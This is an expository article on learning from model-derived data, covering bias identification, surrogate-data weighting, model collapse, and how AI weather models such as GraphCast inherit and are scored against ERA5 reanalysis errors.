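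An analyst can apply the same correction to the training loss instead of a mean, by computing the loss on the filled-in values and then adding the average difference that the true values make to it in the anchor sample. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (Jia and Bradic, 2026) uses a version of this to find relationships that hold across several environments when many outcomes are missing. On bicycle rental data, the method lowered prediction error even with a biased imputation model, provided the bias stayed within a reasonable range. The protection is therefore weaker in practice than in the simple example, where the bias cancels, because a model with many parameters needs an accurate correction for all of them.

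### Why a label alone cannot reveal the bias

Without the thermometers, the analyst has only 10,000 values, each correctly labelled as model-derived, with an average of 15.2 °C. The true average could be 15.0 °C with a bias of +0.2 °C, 15.2 °C with no bias, or 16.2 °C with a bias of −1 °C. All three cases would generate the same values with the same probabilities and the same labels. Any estimation method must therefore give the same answer in all three, and it can be right in at most one.

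More data would make the estimate of the sum of truth and bias more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of that sum is bias. Statisticians say the sum is *identified* but its parts are not. Separating them requires outside information, such as an anchor sample, or a test of the same model in another region if there is reason to think the bias carries over.

With labels, an analyst knows which values may share an unknown error. This is useful once there are observed values to compare them with, and without labels the analyst can't make that comparison. In the pooled data, the hundred readings increase the overall variance by only 0.0004, while chance moves the measured variance by about 0.014, so in practice nobody could identify the readings from the numbers alone.

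The same reasoning applies to a neural network that receives an origin label as an extra input, like the missing-value indicators above. It can learn a different offset for each kind of value if the training data contain both kinds for comparable cases. But if every ocean temperature is model-derived, the network can't separate the effect of being model-derived from that of being at sea. The bias also needn't be a constant offset. For instance, the understatement of the union wage gap grows with the share of wages that the agency imputed.

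### Errors that come and go

A learner can detect some errors from the data alone. Suppose the model's average bias is still 0.2 °C, but only because 4% of the values are 5 °C too warm and the others are correct. A histogram would show a second hump. Taking the median instead of the mean would cut the bias from 0.2 to about 0.05 °C, and discarding the outliers would remove nearly all of it. Both corrections assume that most values are right. If 96% of them were 5 °C too warm, discarding outliers would remove the correct values.

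An intermittent error is detectable because it makes the data inconsistent. For example, a reading jumps away from its neighbours, or the temperature no longer fits the pressure. Any check that only compares values within the data will miss a constant error, because the error cancels when one value is subtracted from another.

In ERA5, some hourly temperatures exceed the maximum given for the same hour because one series has a stronger cold bias than the other. If the biases were equal, there would be no contradiction to notice. A learner who doesn't know the data's origin can tell from the contradiction only that the two series differ. Deciding which to trust requires knowing how ECMWF made them.

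A constant error is also easier for a machine-learning model to learn than a varying one. The model is trained to predict the values in the dataset, and a constant bias in those values is as predictable as the daily cycle.

### Three records and no truth

Comparing datasets can reveal more than checking one alone. *Triple collocation*, which the meteorologist Ad Stoffelen introduced in 1998 for winds over the sea, estimates the size of the random errors in three records of the same quantity, even when the true values are unknown.

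Let x be a thermometer record, y a satellite record and z a reanalysis, all for the same places and times and on the same scale. Subtract each record's own average. Each value is then the true variation plus an error, and the truth cancels when one record is subtracted from another. Multiply two such differences:

(x − y)(x − z) = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₃)

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the errors of the three records. Expanding the right-hand side gives e₁² and three products of errors from different records. If the errors are independent, those products average to zero, so the average of the whole expression is the error variance of the thermometer record. Swapping the letters gives the other two. (The errors must also be unrelated to the true temperature.)

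Subtracting the averages also removes any constant bias, so the method can't measure it. If three records were all 1 K too cold, the method would not detect the error.

Shared ancestry violates the assumption that the records' errors are independent. Suppose all three records have an error variance of 1, but the reanalysis has assimilated the satellite data, so the errors of those two records have a covariance of 0.5. The product e₂e₃ then no longer averages to zero, and the estimated error variance is 1.5 for the thermometers and 0.5 for each of the other two. The thermometers, the only independent record, appear to have three times the error variance of the others, although all three records are equally accurate. If the second and third records were copies of each other, both would appear to have no error.

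Datasets often share sources. Satellite retrievals may take their prior information from a weather model, and that model may have assimilated earlier satellite data. Similarly, several AI weather models trained on ERA5 don't provide independent evidence about the weather, even if their designs differ. No one can detect this dependence from an origin label that reads only "model-derived". The label would have to list the data and models used to produce the value.

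### Training on surrogate data

Training a large model involves the same trade-off as estimating the average temperature. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) use *surrogate data* to mean any cheaper substitute for the data one wants, whether from another population or from a generative model. They minimise a weighted loss, giving weight 1 − *w* to the average loss over real examples and *w* to the average loss over surrogate examples. When the task is estimating a mean, this method gives exactly the errors calculated above.

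For other models they propose an approximate law for the excess error, the part that better training data could remove:

excess error ≈ w²B + [w² S^(1/β) + (1 − w)² R^(1/β)]^β

B is the error that would remain with unlimited surrogate data and no real data. S is the additional error from having only m surrogate examples, R is the error from training on the n real examples alone, and β is an exponent fitted to the results. Setting β = 1, B = b², S = t²/m and R = s²/n gives the formula for the temperature example. The first term matters most because it doesn't depend on m and can be reduced only by lowering the weight.

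Jain and colleagues tested the law using Rotten Tomatoes reviews as surrogates for IMDB film reviews, one set of small photographs for another with different categories, and male cancer patients for female ones. The law predicted the test error fairly well. Training on both sources with a good weight on the surrogates beat training on either source alone, but adding unweighted surrogates could make the result worse.

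Surrogate data helped even when they were unrelated to the real data. Jain and colleagues explain this with Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics. When estimating three or more means at once, pulling all the estimates toward an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces the total error. A benefit from surrogate data therefore doesn't prove that they contain information about the target, since they may only be keeping the model from fitting noise.

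In practice, Jain and colleagues suggest choosing the weight that gives the lowest error on real examples held out of training, which again serve as an anchor sample. Their experiments with natural datasets used surrogates from other people or patients, so they test the effect of biased surrogates, but not of surrogates that a model made from the same observations as those in the real set.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that if surrogate data differ persistently from real data, any fixed weight on them leaves an error that remains however much real data is added, so the best weight tends to zero as real data grow. In the temperature example, a fixed weight of 0.20 leaves an error of at least 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.0016. With 10,000 thermometers, the readings alone would give an error of 0.0001, and the best weight on the model would be about 0.0025. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) proves that,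 for a common type of regression, there is an optimal ratio of synthetic to real data, beyond which adding more synthetic data does harm. Model-derived values are most useful when observations are scarce, which is also when their bias is hardest to measure.

### Training repeatedly on model output

So far the model-derived data came from a fixed source. If models train on the output of earlier models, errors can build up from one generation to the next. The resulting decline is called *model collapse*, a term Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024.

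Suppose we again start with a hundred thermometer readings, and each later generation trains only on a hundred values drawn from the previous generation's estimate. The sampling is fair, so it adds no bias, but each generation adds a random error with a variance of 0.01. After a hundred generations the total variance is 1.00, so the estimate is no better than a single thermometer reading. If the generations also re-estimate the spread of temperatures, it eventually shrinks toward zero.

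Keeping the old data prevents most of this. If each generation trains on the original readings plus everything generated since, the error variance after t generations is 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds 0.01 × π²/6, or about 0.0164. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a wide class of statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing them.

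But 0.0164 is still worse than the 0.010 available from the original readings alone. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, note that a learner here would do better to put all the weight on the first batch. Accumulation avoids a disaster, but the generated values add only noise.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and *Position* (2025) argues that researchers debating collapse often mean different things by it. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) say that a process collapses if its long-run error stays above some fixed level however large the initial sample. Accumulation does not collapse by this definition, because the 0.0164 would shrink with more thermometers. It does fail the test in Turgeman and Tirer (2026), *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, which requires the error to go to zero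 as the generations continue.

A steady supply of new real data meets even the stricter standard. Turgeman and Tirer consider a learner that pools all its data without origin labels, where each new batch mixes real values with the current model's output. They prove that, for normally distributed data, the estimate converges to the truth if any fixed, nonzero share of each batch is real. The share can also decline, as long as each round's new real data, taken as a fraction of the whole pool, sum to infinity over all rounds. With equal batches, a real share that falls like 1/log t, where t is the round number, is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not.

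However, convergence can be extremely slow. Amin and colleagues find that the error variance after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t if at least half of each batch is real. If more than half is synthetic, it falls like 1/t^(2(1 − α)), where α is the synthetic share. Halving the variance then takes 32 times as many rounds at 90% synthetic, compared with twice as many when at least half the batch is real.

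Amin and colleagues also study classification, where the labels are answers such as yes or no. In this task, the learner can stop improving altogether. If more than half of the new labels come from the previous classifier, most labels in the region where it is wrong will repeat its mistake, and so will a learner that simply picks the best fit to the data. Other algorithms can still reach the right answer without origin labels, but they use the earlier classifiers as well as the data. Access to those classifiers partly makes up for not knowing which labels are false, though Amin and colleagues leave aside how much computation the algorithms need.

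These results rely on well-behaved statistical models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood estimation avoids collapse under the usual assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse requires more human data than earlier work implied.

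### What a label is worth

*Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) calculates how much labels help in this setting. The learner estimates the frequencies of a fixed set of outcomes, and a share *a* of each new batch is real. In most regimes, and up to constant factors, a batch of n unlabelled values is about as informative as n × a² real ones. With perfect labels, it is as informative as the n × a real values it contains.

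If the unlabelled batch had the same proportions as the temperature example, with 100 real values among 10,100, it would give a learner about as much information as one real value. Perfect labels would let the learner use all 100 real values.

Imperfect labels recover much less. A watermark detector that is right 95% of the time, for real and synthetic values alike, would pass 95 of the hundred real values but also 500 of the 10,000 synthetic ones. By Kanabar and Gastpar's formula, the batch would then be worth about 15 real values. They conclude that labels help substantially only if the rate at which synthetic data pass the detector falls as the share of real data falls. This favours recording origin when the data are made over trying to detect it later.

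Once labels exist, the learner can choose how much to trust each kind of data. He and colleagues analyse a process that receives n new real values and m synthetic ones in each round and discards everything older, perhaps because privacy law requires it. Let V be the long-run error variance when the individual values have a variance of 1, and this time let *w* be the weight on the *real* data. The synthetic mean inherits the previous round's error and adds its own sampling error, so

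V = w²/n + (1 − w)² (V + 1/m)

Solving for V and minimising it gives an optimal weight of (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, where k = n/m. When n = m, this is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Plain pooling, which weights each value equally, is never optimal.

Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, found the same 0.618 for regression models with more parameters than data points. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, the best weight on real data was between one half and one in the cases they could solve. If no new real outcomes arrive after the first round, the best weight on the real data is 1, so the synthetic data should be ignored. They also examined a setting similar to imputation, where only some new cases receive real outcomes and the model fills in the rest. For some ratios of parameters to data, pooling the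 real and filled-in outcomes fails to prevent collapse.

With 100 real and 10,000 synthetic values per round, the formula of He and colleagues gives the real data a weight of only 0.095. The long-run error is 0.00095, compared with 0.0050 for plain pooling and 0.010 for the newest readings alone. Plain pooling made the error four times as large in the first example, but it helps here because these synthetic values have no bias of their own and preserve what the model learned from earlier readings that are no longer available.

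Suppose instead that a weather model has a warm bias, so each round's synthetic values are 0.2 °C warmer than the estimate that produced them. The bias then accumulates until it reaches (1 − w)/w × 0.2 °C. At the supposedly optimal weight of w = 0.095, it would settle at 1.9 °C, more than nine times the original error. At w = 0.618, it would settle at 0.12 °C.

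## Reanalysis errors and what weather models learned from them

To show that a weather model inherited an error from a reanalysis, researchers need to know where the reanalysis is wrong and what the model predicts there, and they seldom know both. Researchers found the best-documented case, in the Ethiopian Highlands, while looking for something else.

### Warm mornings in Ethiopia

Christensen and colleagues set out to study the mistakes that GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, makes in the first few hours of a forecast. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead, on a grid of about 25 km. Google DeepMind trained it on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, using a squared-error score in which 2-metre temperature counts as much as an upper-air variable does across all 37 levels combined. An error in ERA5's 2-metre temperature therefore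 had a good chance of affecting what GraphCast learned.

They started a GraphCast forecast from ERA5 every six hours from 2014 to 2016 and compared each one with ERA5 six hours later. They chose years inside the training period to see how closely GraphCast reproduces its training data. On some mornings its forecast for 06 UTC (9 am in Ethiopia) was up to 5 K colder than ERA5 over an area about 1,000 km wide, centred roughly on Addis Ababa. The cold patch appeared on 23 January 2016, was gone the next day and came back on the 25th.

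Christensen and colleagues counted an error event whenever the forecast averaged more than 1.5 K too cold over a 6° by 6° box. Events occurred on 7.2% of dates at 06 UTC, 1.5% at 00 UTC, and 0.2% or less at 12 and 18 UTC. In the other years they sampled, the 06 UTC rate ranged from 0.5% in 2000 to 8.0% in 1980.

The evidence pointed to an error in ERA5 rather than some short-lived kind of weather that was in the observations but not in GraphCast's forecasts. ERA5's air temperature at head height jumped up and down from day to day, while GraphCast's forecasts were smooth. ECMWF's physics-based background forecasts were also smooth, and its operational analyses jumped like ERA5. Nothing else in ERA5 was unusual on those mornings, including cloud, rain, humidity, and the temperatures of the ground and the air higher up. Real weather doesn't warm a region that size by several degrees at head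 height and leave the ground below and the air above unchanged.

The ECMWF members of the team found the cause. A cluster of Ethiopian stations often skips the 06 UTC report and sends one at 09 UTC, which is local noon. The assimilation scheme for 2-metre temperature accepts reports up to three hours from the analysis time, so it compares a noon reading with a 9 am forecast. The highlands warm quickly during the morning, so the two usually differ by more than the 7.5 K limit and the scheme rejects the reading. On days when the temperature rises less, the difference stays within the limit and the scheme treats the reading as a 9 am measurement. The stations often report at 03 UTC too, but when two reports are equally close in time the scheme uses the later one, so the error is always warm.

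In the earlier single-station example, a reading 7 K above the forecast raised the analysis by 2.5 K. Two neighbouring stations with the same fault would raise it by 3.7 K. Only 20 to 30 readings usually constrain the whole region, so there are few good ones nearby to dilute the bad ones.

### How much GraphCast absorbed

A model minimises squared error by predicting the average of what the training data are likely to show. If GraphCast couldn't predict which mornings would have the fault, its forecasts should have been slightly too warm every morning. Christensen and colleagues tested this by removing the error events and examining the remaining 06 UTC forecasts. These were 0.14 K too warm on average over the Ethiopian box, whereas forecasts for land elsewhere tended to be slightly too cold at that hour. Ethiopia's bias was at the 98.8th percentile among about 186,000 randomly placed land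 boxes of the same size.

The bias is significant at the 5% level and in the predicted direction, but it is small. About one box in ten has a bias at least as large in magnitude, and other parts of Africa have similar biases.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that GraphCast "largely ignored" the error, because it did not reproduce the jumps and the lasting effects were slight. They also see a hint that it detected a problem. The faulty mornings tend to fall on days with a small temperature range, so a model could have learned to forecast some of them. GraphCast may instead have detected the mismatch between the 2-metre field and the air above it.

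A rough calculation suggests that the 0.14 K bias may not show that GraphCast recognised the error. The false warming is typically about 3 K. If it occurs on 7.2% of mornings, a model that couldn't distinguish the faulty mornings and simply forecast the average would be 0.072 × 3 = 0.22 K too warm. The rates for the sampled periods average 4.4%, which gives 0.13 K, about the same as the measured bias. GraphCast never forecast the jumps, but a model that forecast the average wouldn't have forecast them either.

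The evidence from faulty starting fields is stronger. When GraphCast started from a 06 UTC field that contained the error, its forecasts for 12 UTC were 0.15 K too cold on average, compared with 0.045 K too cold from clean fields. The difference of about 0.1 K is only some 3% or 4% of the false warmth in the starting field, and it has the opposite sign. So GraphCast discarded nearly all of the false warmth and overcorrected a little. It may have learned to do this from examples, since at the sampled rates its training years included something like 600 mornings with a warm patch at 06 UTC that had vanished by noon UTC. (The two groups of days also differ in their weather, so some of the 0.1 K may have nothing to do with the fault.)

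The paper recommends using ERA5's own uncertainty estimate to give doubtful values less weight in training. At Addis Ababa, the spread between the ten runs was only a weak sign of error. It was larger when the error was larger, but in the tenth of cases with the biggest errors, where the actual error was 3.0 K, the spread was 0.51 K, compared with about 0.45 K in all the other cases. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared spread would leave the worst cases with (0.45/0.51)² = 78% of the weight of the others. The approach may work better for errors that the ten runs disagree about.

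Fixing the assimilation would do more. Christensen and colleagues suggest comparing each reading with a background forecast for the hour when the station took it, and using reports evenly from before and after the analysis time. They say it would be better still to have the main 4D-Var system produce the 2-metre temperatures.

They also recommend comparing short machine-learning forecasts with the training data as an easy way to find faults in a reanalysis. Their maps for 1980 and 1990 show more such patches in other regions, which nobody has explained yet. The method revealed the Ethiopian fault because the fault was intermittent. If the noon readings had warmed the analysis every morning, GraphCast would have learned to forecast the extra warmth, and the difference between the forecast and the reanalysis would have been roughly zero.

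### A cold stratosphere and a partial correction

ECMWF has rerun ERA5 for 2000 to 2006 to correct an error in the temperature of the lower stratosphere, roughly 15 to 20 km up. Having both versions makes a before-and-after experiment possible.

ERA5's stratospheric temperature bias in the affected years was cold, although published descriptions disagree about its sign. Simmons, Soci and colleagues (2020), in *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1*, compared ERA5's background forecasts with weather-balloon readings and found the forecasts substantially colder in those years. ECMWF's user documentation also describes a cold bias, as do Tao, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings*. However, *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026), which describes an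 ECMWF machine-learning model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, calls the bias warm. The confusion may have arisen because the forecast model's bias does turn warm above the 20 hPa level, approximately. The mistake didn't affect the training of AIFS-SUBS, because Schloer and colleagues replaced the faulty years with the corrected ones.

The forecast model behind ERA5 is too cold at this height, and balloon readings normally correct it. How far each balloon's correction spreads depends on assumed error correlations. ECMWF had two sets of these, one from a recent period and one from 1979, and used the recent set for 2000 onward. In the recent set, the correlations fall off over shorter distances (260 km instead of 425 km in one tropical example), so each balloon corrected a smaller area. Until mid-2006, there was too little accurate data to limit the model's bias. After that, satellites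 that measure how the atmosphere bends GPS signals supplied enough, and the shorter correlations mattered much less.

Other satellites were already measuring the lower stratosphere, but they couldn't correct the cold bias. Satellite instruments are also biased, and the assimilation system estimates their biases by comparing their readings with all its other information. Because the balloon data now counted for less, the system compared the satellite readings mainly with the model, which was too cold. As Simmons and colleagues explain, the system then overestimated the satellites' warm bias and adjusted their readings toward the model. Anyone who checked only the adjusted readings would have found that they agreed well with the analysis.

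The corrected version, ERA5.1, covers 2000 to 2006 and uses the 1979 correlations. Tao and colleagues used it to test FM-Cast, their model for forecasting sudden stratospheric warmings. In these events the winter winds that circle the Arctic reverse, and the polar stratosphere warms by up to 50 °C within days. They trained FM-Cast on ERA5, then retrained it from scratch with ERA5.1 for the affected years, and compared forecasts of 18 events between 1998 and 2024. For several events the retrained model predicted stronger winds, or a later or weaker collapse. But its scores were not systematically better, and the borderline events were just as hard to predict.

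Tao and colleagues offer two reasons. Splicing two versions of a dataset may create jumps that confuse the model, and with only 21 to 23 events in each training set, small changes in the data can shift the results. The small sample is a real problem. The splicing argument is harder to accept, because Simmons and colleagues found that the merged record is generally *more* consistent over time than ERA5 alone. The original has the abrupt drop, at the start of 2000. (Both versions have other problems in the upper stratosphere, which FM-Cast also uses.)

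The design of the experiment suggests simpler explanations. Tao and colleagues judged the forecasts mainly by the wind at 10 hPa, well above the cold layer, and the two versions of ERA5 overlap almost completely on their graphs of that wind. The correction also changed little of the training data. They trained three models, each without its test years. The model tested on 1998 to 2004 trained on only two corrected winters out of 38, and the other two trained on six and seven. A null result was therefore likely from the start, and it leaves open whether FM-Cast inherited the cold bias. Comparing its temperature forecasts at 70 hPa with balloon readings would be a better test.

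### Retraining a model on its own analyses

Since nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere, Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025), in *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, treated ERA5 as the truth. They took its values at 500 points on each level of a coarse global grid, about 11% of the total, and added random errors to make artificial observations. They assimilated these observations with SPEEDY, a simple physics-based model with eight levels. This produced a reanalysis for 1981 to 2009 that contained SPEEDY's errors, which they could measure exactly against ERA5.

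Their hybrid model combines SPEEDY with a machine-learning component that learns to improve its six-hour forecasts. They trained one version on the truth and another on the SPEEDY reanalysis. They then used the second version to make a new reanalysis and retrained the hybrid on that. Each version produced analyses for 2011, and the table gives the change in their error compared with using SPEEDY alone.

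| Quantity | Trained on the truth | Trained on SPEEDY's analyses | Retrained on the hybrid's analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, upper troposphere | −35.3% | −17.9% | −19.9% |
| Temperature, lowest level | −46.3% | +2.4% | +13.5% |
| Humidity, lowest level | −48.5% | −0.1% | +8.3% |
| Surface pressure | −93% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

Surface pressure is the clearest case of inheritance. SPEEDY's coarse grid flattens the mountains, so its ground is at the wrong height, and its analyses have an average pressure error of about 17.5 hPa. Training on the truth cut this to 1.3 hPa, so the hybrid could learn the correction. Training on analyses that contained the error left it unchanged. The two versions had the same design and observations and differed only in their training data.

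At the lowest level, retraining increased the temperature biases. The worst changes were near the poles and over ice, where the hybrid did poorly even after training on the truth, so the second round amplified an existing weakness. This resembles the accumulating warm bias calculated earlier, although here new observations entered at every step and there were only two rounds. Higher up, where the first round had already helped, the second did little harm and sometimes helped slightly more.

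Despite these results, after one to three days the two versions trained on imperfect analyses forecast most variables better than the one trained on the truth. Elliott and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing, since a forecast with less variation across the map avoids large misses and so gets a lower squared error. They also think the imperfect analyses fitted the hybrid's own behaviour better. Anyone who judged the training data by five-day forecast scores would have preferred the data with errors.

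### Errors that never go away

A forecast's error against a thermometer is the sum of two differences:

forecast − reading = (forecast − ERA5) + (ERA5 − reading)

Training on ERA5 reduces the first difference but not the second. If ERA5 is always 4 K too warm somewhere, a perfectly trained model will be 4 K too warm there as well. This is a strong reason to expect models to inherit constant errors, but it is still an inference until someone compares the model with independent observations.

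Many studies can't make that comparison because ERA5 is also their reference. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) notes that earlier work on generative assimilation often scored its results against ERA5, or discarded station readings that disagreed with it, and so could not test whether the new methods correct ERA5's biases. The choice of reference also greatly changes the scores. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found much lower wind errors against ERA5 than against its 12 stations, between 1.14 and 1.31 m/s for all three models. One of the three, ECMWF's physics-based forecast, never trained on ERA5, so training on ERA5 can't fully explain the difference. Any smooth gridded forecast will score better against another smooth grid than against measurements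 from a single location.

**Arctic surface temperature.** Over winter sea ice, ERA5 is about 4 K too warm near the surface. Earlier studies traced this to the forecast model, which lacks an insulating layer of snow on the ice, and few instruments in the region provide data to correct it. In *Machine Learning Eliminates Reanalysis Warm Bias and Reveals Weaker Winter Surface Cooling*, Hossain, Keil and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the measurements of four field expeditions from 16 ERA5 variables. On a fifth expedition, held out of training, the network reduced the temperature error by 34% and removed most of the winter bias. ERA5's surface energy budget implies that the ice thickens by 150 to 200 cm over a winter, while the corrected version gives 80 to 120 cm, in line with satellite estimates.

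The measurements also show that the Arctic winter has two typical states. The surface loses about 45 watts per square metre through infrared radiation under clear skies, but only about 5 under cloud. ERA5 does not reproduce this split, so a model trained on it has no examples of the real pattern. Hossain and colleagues measured errors in ERA5, not in weather models trained on it, so it is an inference that those models inherit the errors, though a safe one for the 4 K bias.

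ERA5's rainfall comes from the forecast model and isn't directly corrected with rain gauge data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, acknowledges that observations constrain this rainfall poorly. Yet its rules require participants to train their AI components only on ERA5, and the organisers judge the results against ERA5. A model that produced more realistic rain than ERA5 would therefore score worse. The comparison also can't measure how much of ERA5's rainfall error the models inherited, so we can only infer it.

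**Weak cyclones.** Christensen and colleagues put ERA5's effective resolution, the size of the smallest features it represents properly, at about 250 km, much coarser than its grid. The strongest winds of a tropical cyclone usually blow within a few tens of kilometres of the centre, so ERA5 smooths them out, and a model trained on the smoothed storms should produce weak storms too. This effect on models is inferred from ERA5's resolution, not measured. Schloer and colleagues evaluate tropical cyclones against IBTrACS, an archive of observed storm tracks, and all other variables against ERA5. Some developers also train on observed storm records.

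### False trends

An error can also change when the observing network changes, even if the forecast model and the assimilation software stay the same. In the earlier example, a single station cut a constant cold bias of 1 K to 0.64 K. If years later ten stations are reporting, with a combined weight of 0.85, the bias falls to 0.15 K, and the record shows about 0.5 K of warming even though the climate didn't change.

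Thorne and Vose (2010), in *Reanalyses Suitable for Characterizing Long-Term Trends*, describe this problem in the reanalyses of the time. In JRA-25, a Japanese reanalysis, rainfall changed dramatically when a new satellite microwave instrument came into use. Thorne and Vose write each reanalysis value as the truth plus a function of errors from the observations, the model, the method and the background forecast. These errors interact, so nobody can separate them afterwards using a single reanalysis. Reanalysis producers use every available observation because they aim for the best analysis at each moment. Thorne and Vose argue that a record meant for studying trends should rely on a stable set of long-running stations and satellites, even if that makes individual days less accurate.

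ERA5 also has such jumps, especially in the upper stratosphere. Simmons and colleagues report that its temperatures at 1 to 3 hPa, about 40 to 50 km up, took on the forecast model's warm bias in the first half of 1979 because no suitable satellite data were available. The temperatures dropped sharply when the data became available at the end of June. A shortage of the same data in early 1985 produced another false spike.

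Whether machine-learning models learn these trends probably depends on their inputs. A weather model that receives only the current state of the atmosphere has no direct information about the year, so it should learn a blend of the biases of different periods. A climate model that also receives the carbon dioxide concentration is at greater risk of learning the trends. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily while the observing network has grown, so the model could mistake warming that came from extra stations for an effect of the gas. This is an inference from how such models work. Thorne and Vose wrote before such models existed, and *AIMIP Phase 1* warns that observations constrain some of ERA5's climate trends poorly but uses ERA5 for both training and scoring.

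### A cold bias that comes from the calendar

AI weather models can also run cold because most of their training data comes from decades when the planet was cooler, which can happen even without errors in ERA5. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined NVIDIA's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, whose training data has a midpoint in the late 1990s, on northern-winter land temperatures from December 2020 to February 2025. FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.35 K too cold two days ahead and 0.45 K too cold nine days ahead, while Pangu-Weather's were 0.26 K and 0.07 K too cold. On average, the forecasts looked like the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

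The cold bias was largest in hot conditions. In the hottest tenth of nine-day forecasts, FourCastNet was 0.91 K too cold and Pangu was 0.34 K too cold. In the coldest tenth, FourCastNet had almost no bias and Pangu was slightly too warm. This fits the training data, which contained two to three times as many examples of recent cold extremes as of recent hot extremes.

Landsberg and Barnes measured all of these biases against ERA5, which is the first difference in the equation above. Any error the models inherited unchanged from ERA5 would cancel out of that difference, so the models added the cold bias themselves. However, the two weather models started from the US weather service's analyses, so part of the gap could be a disagreement between those analyses and ERA5. This might help explain why Pangu's bias shrank with time, when a pull toward an older climate would be expected to grow.

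ACE2, a climate model from the research institute Ai2, avoids this complication because it started from ERA5. Landsberg and Barnes tested it on 1996 to 2010, years left out of its training data. The average year in the training data was about 1975, and the model was 0.35 K too cold in the test years even though it receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. The bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed fastest. It was also larger for cold days than for hot ones, and cold days had warmed more.

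A more accurate reanalysis of the same decades wouldn't fix this, because the past really was colder. Landsberg and Barnes mention adding climate-model simulations of warmer decades to the training data as one remedy. This would supply the missing warm conditions, but it would also introduce the climate model's errors.

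## Weather models trained and tested on direct observations

Developers usually test a model trained on ERA5 against ERA5 itself, so the model scores better if it copies ERA5's mistakes. In the Arctic winter, for example, ERA5 is about 4 K too warm over sea ice. Suppose model A reproduces this bias in full, model B removes half of it, and both also make random errors of 2 K. Against ERA5, A has a root-mean-square error of 2.0 K and B has one of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 K, so A looks better. Against a perfect thermometer, B's error is still 2.8 K, but A's is √(2² + 4²) = 4.5 K.

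More generally, let b be ERA5's bias, c the share of it that a model reproduces, and s² the variance of the model's random errors. The mean squared error is

against ERA5: (1 − c)² b² + s²

against the truth: c² b² + s²

The error against ERA5 is smallest when the model copies all of ERA5's bias (c = 1), while the error against the true atmosphere is smallest when it copies none of it (c = 0). A developer who tunes a model on ERA5 scores therefore pushes c toward 1. The scores improve as c rises, and only independent observations can show that the true error is growing.

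### Changing the reference

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested how much the choice of reference affects the measured errors of seven AI weather models over India: NVIDIA's FourCastNet and its successor FourCastNet-SFNO, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, Microsoft's Aurora, and ECMWF's AIFS. Every forecast started from ERA5. Gupta and colleagues calculated the average errors in surface temperature and wind for 2022 against several references, including ERA5, ECMWF's operational high-resolution system (HRES) and readings from 458 Indian weather stations.

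All the models did worst against the stations, with errors 15–45% larger than against ERA5. Gupta and colleagues conclude that benchmarks based on reanalysis can overstate forecast skill. The gap alone is weak evidence of copied errors, though, because of the mismatch between a station and a grid box. If this mismatch is independent of the forecast error, it needs to be only 57% as large as the forecast error to produce a 15% gap, and about equal to it to produce a 45% gap. ERA5's own assimilation scheme assumes a typical mismatch of 2 K for station temperatures. That would account for the whole range of gaps if the forecasts were wrong by 1.9 to 3.5 K, even with an unbiased ERA5. (It would not explain why the gap grew with time, to a factor of about two after 15 days. A fixed mismatch should matter less as forecast errors grow.)

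The models' forecasts tended to be closest to the data they had trained on. Most had their smallest errors against ERA5. Aurora, which trained on HRES and many other datasets besides ERA5, had its smallest errors against HRES. GraphCast trained first on ERA5 and then on several years of HRES, and its forecasts were closest to ERA5 up to a day ahead and closest to HRES after that. Local effects at stations can't explain this pattern, because neither ERA5 nor HRES is a set of station measurements. Starting each forecast from ERA5 may explain some of it, mainly in the first days.

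The ranking of the models also seems to depend on the reference. On a map of one-day forecasts for 15 July 2022, GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast had the smallest temperature biases against ERA5, while Aurora and the two FourCastNets had larger regional errors. Against the stations over the whole year, AIFS and Aurora were the most accurate for temperature, FourCastNet and GraphCast tied for best on east-west wind, and AIFS was best on north-south wind. Because the map covers one day and the station results cover a year, this is only weak evidence that Aurora ranked lower on the map because the reference was ERA5.

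Rain provides better evidence of an inherited error. ERA5 assimilates no rainfall measurements from India, so its monsoon rainfall values there come from a forecast model. GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS predicted daily rainfall amounts distributed much like ERA5's, but they predicted too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain compared with India's rain-gauge data. Over the season, GraphCast's and AIFS's predicted rainfall correlated more strongly with ERA5 than with the gauges.

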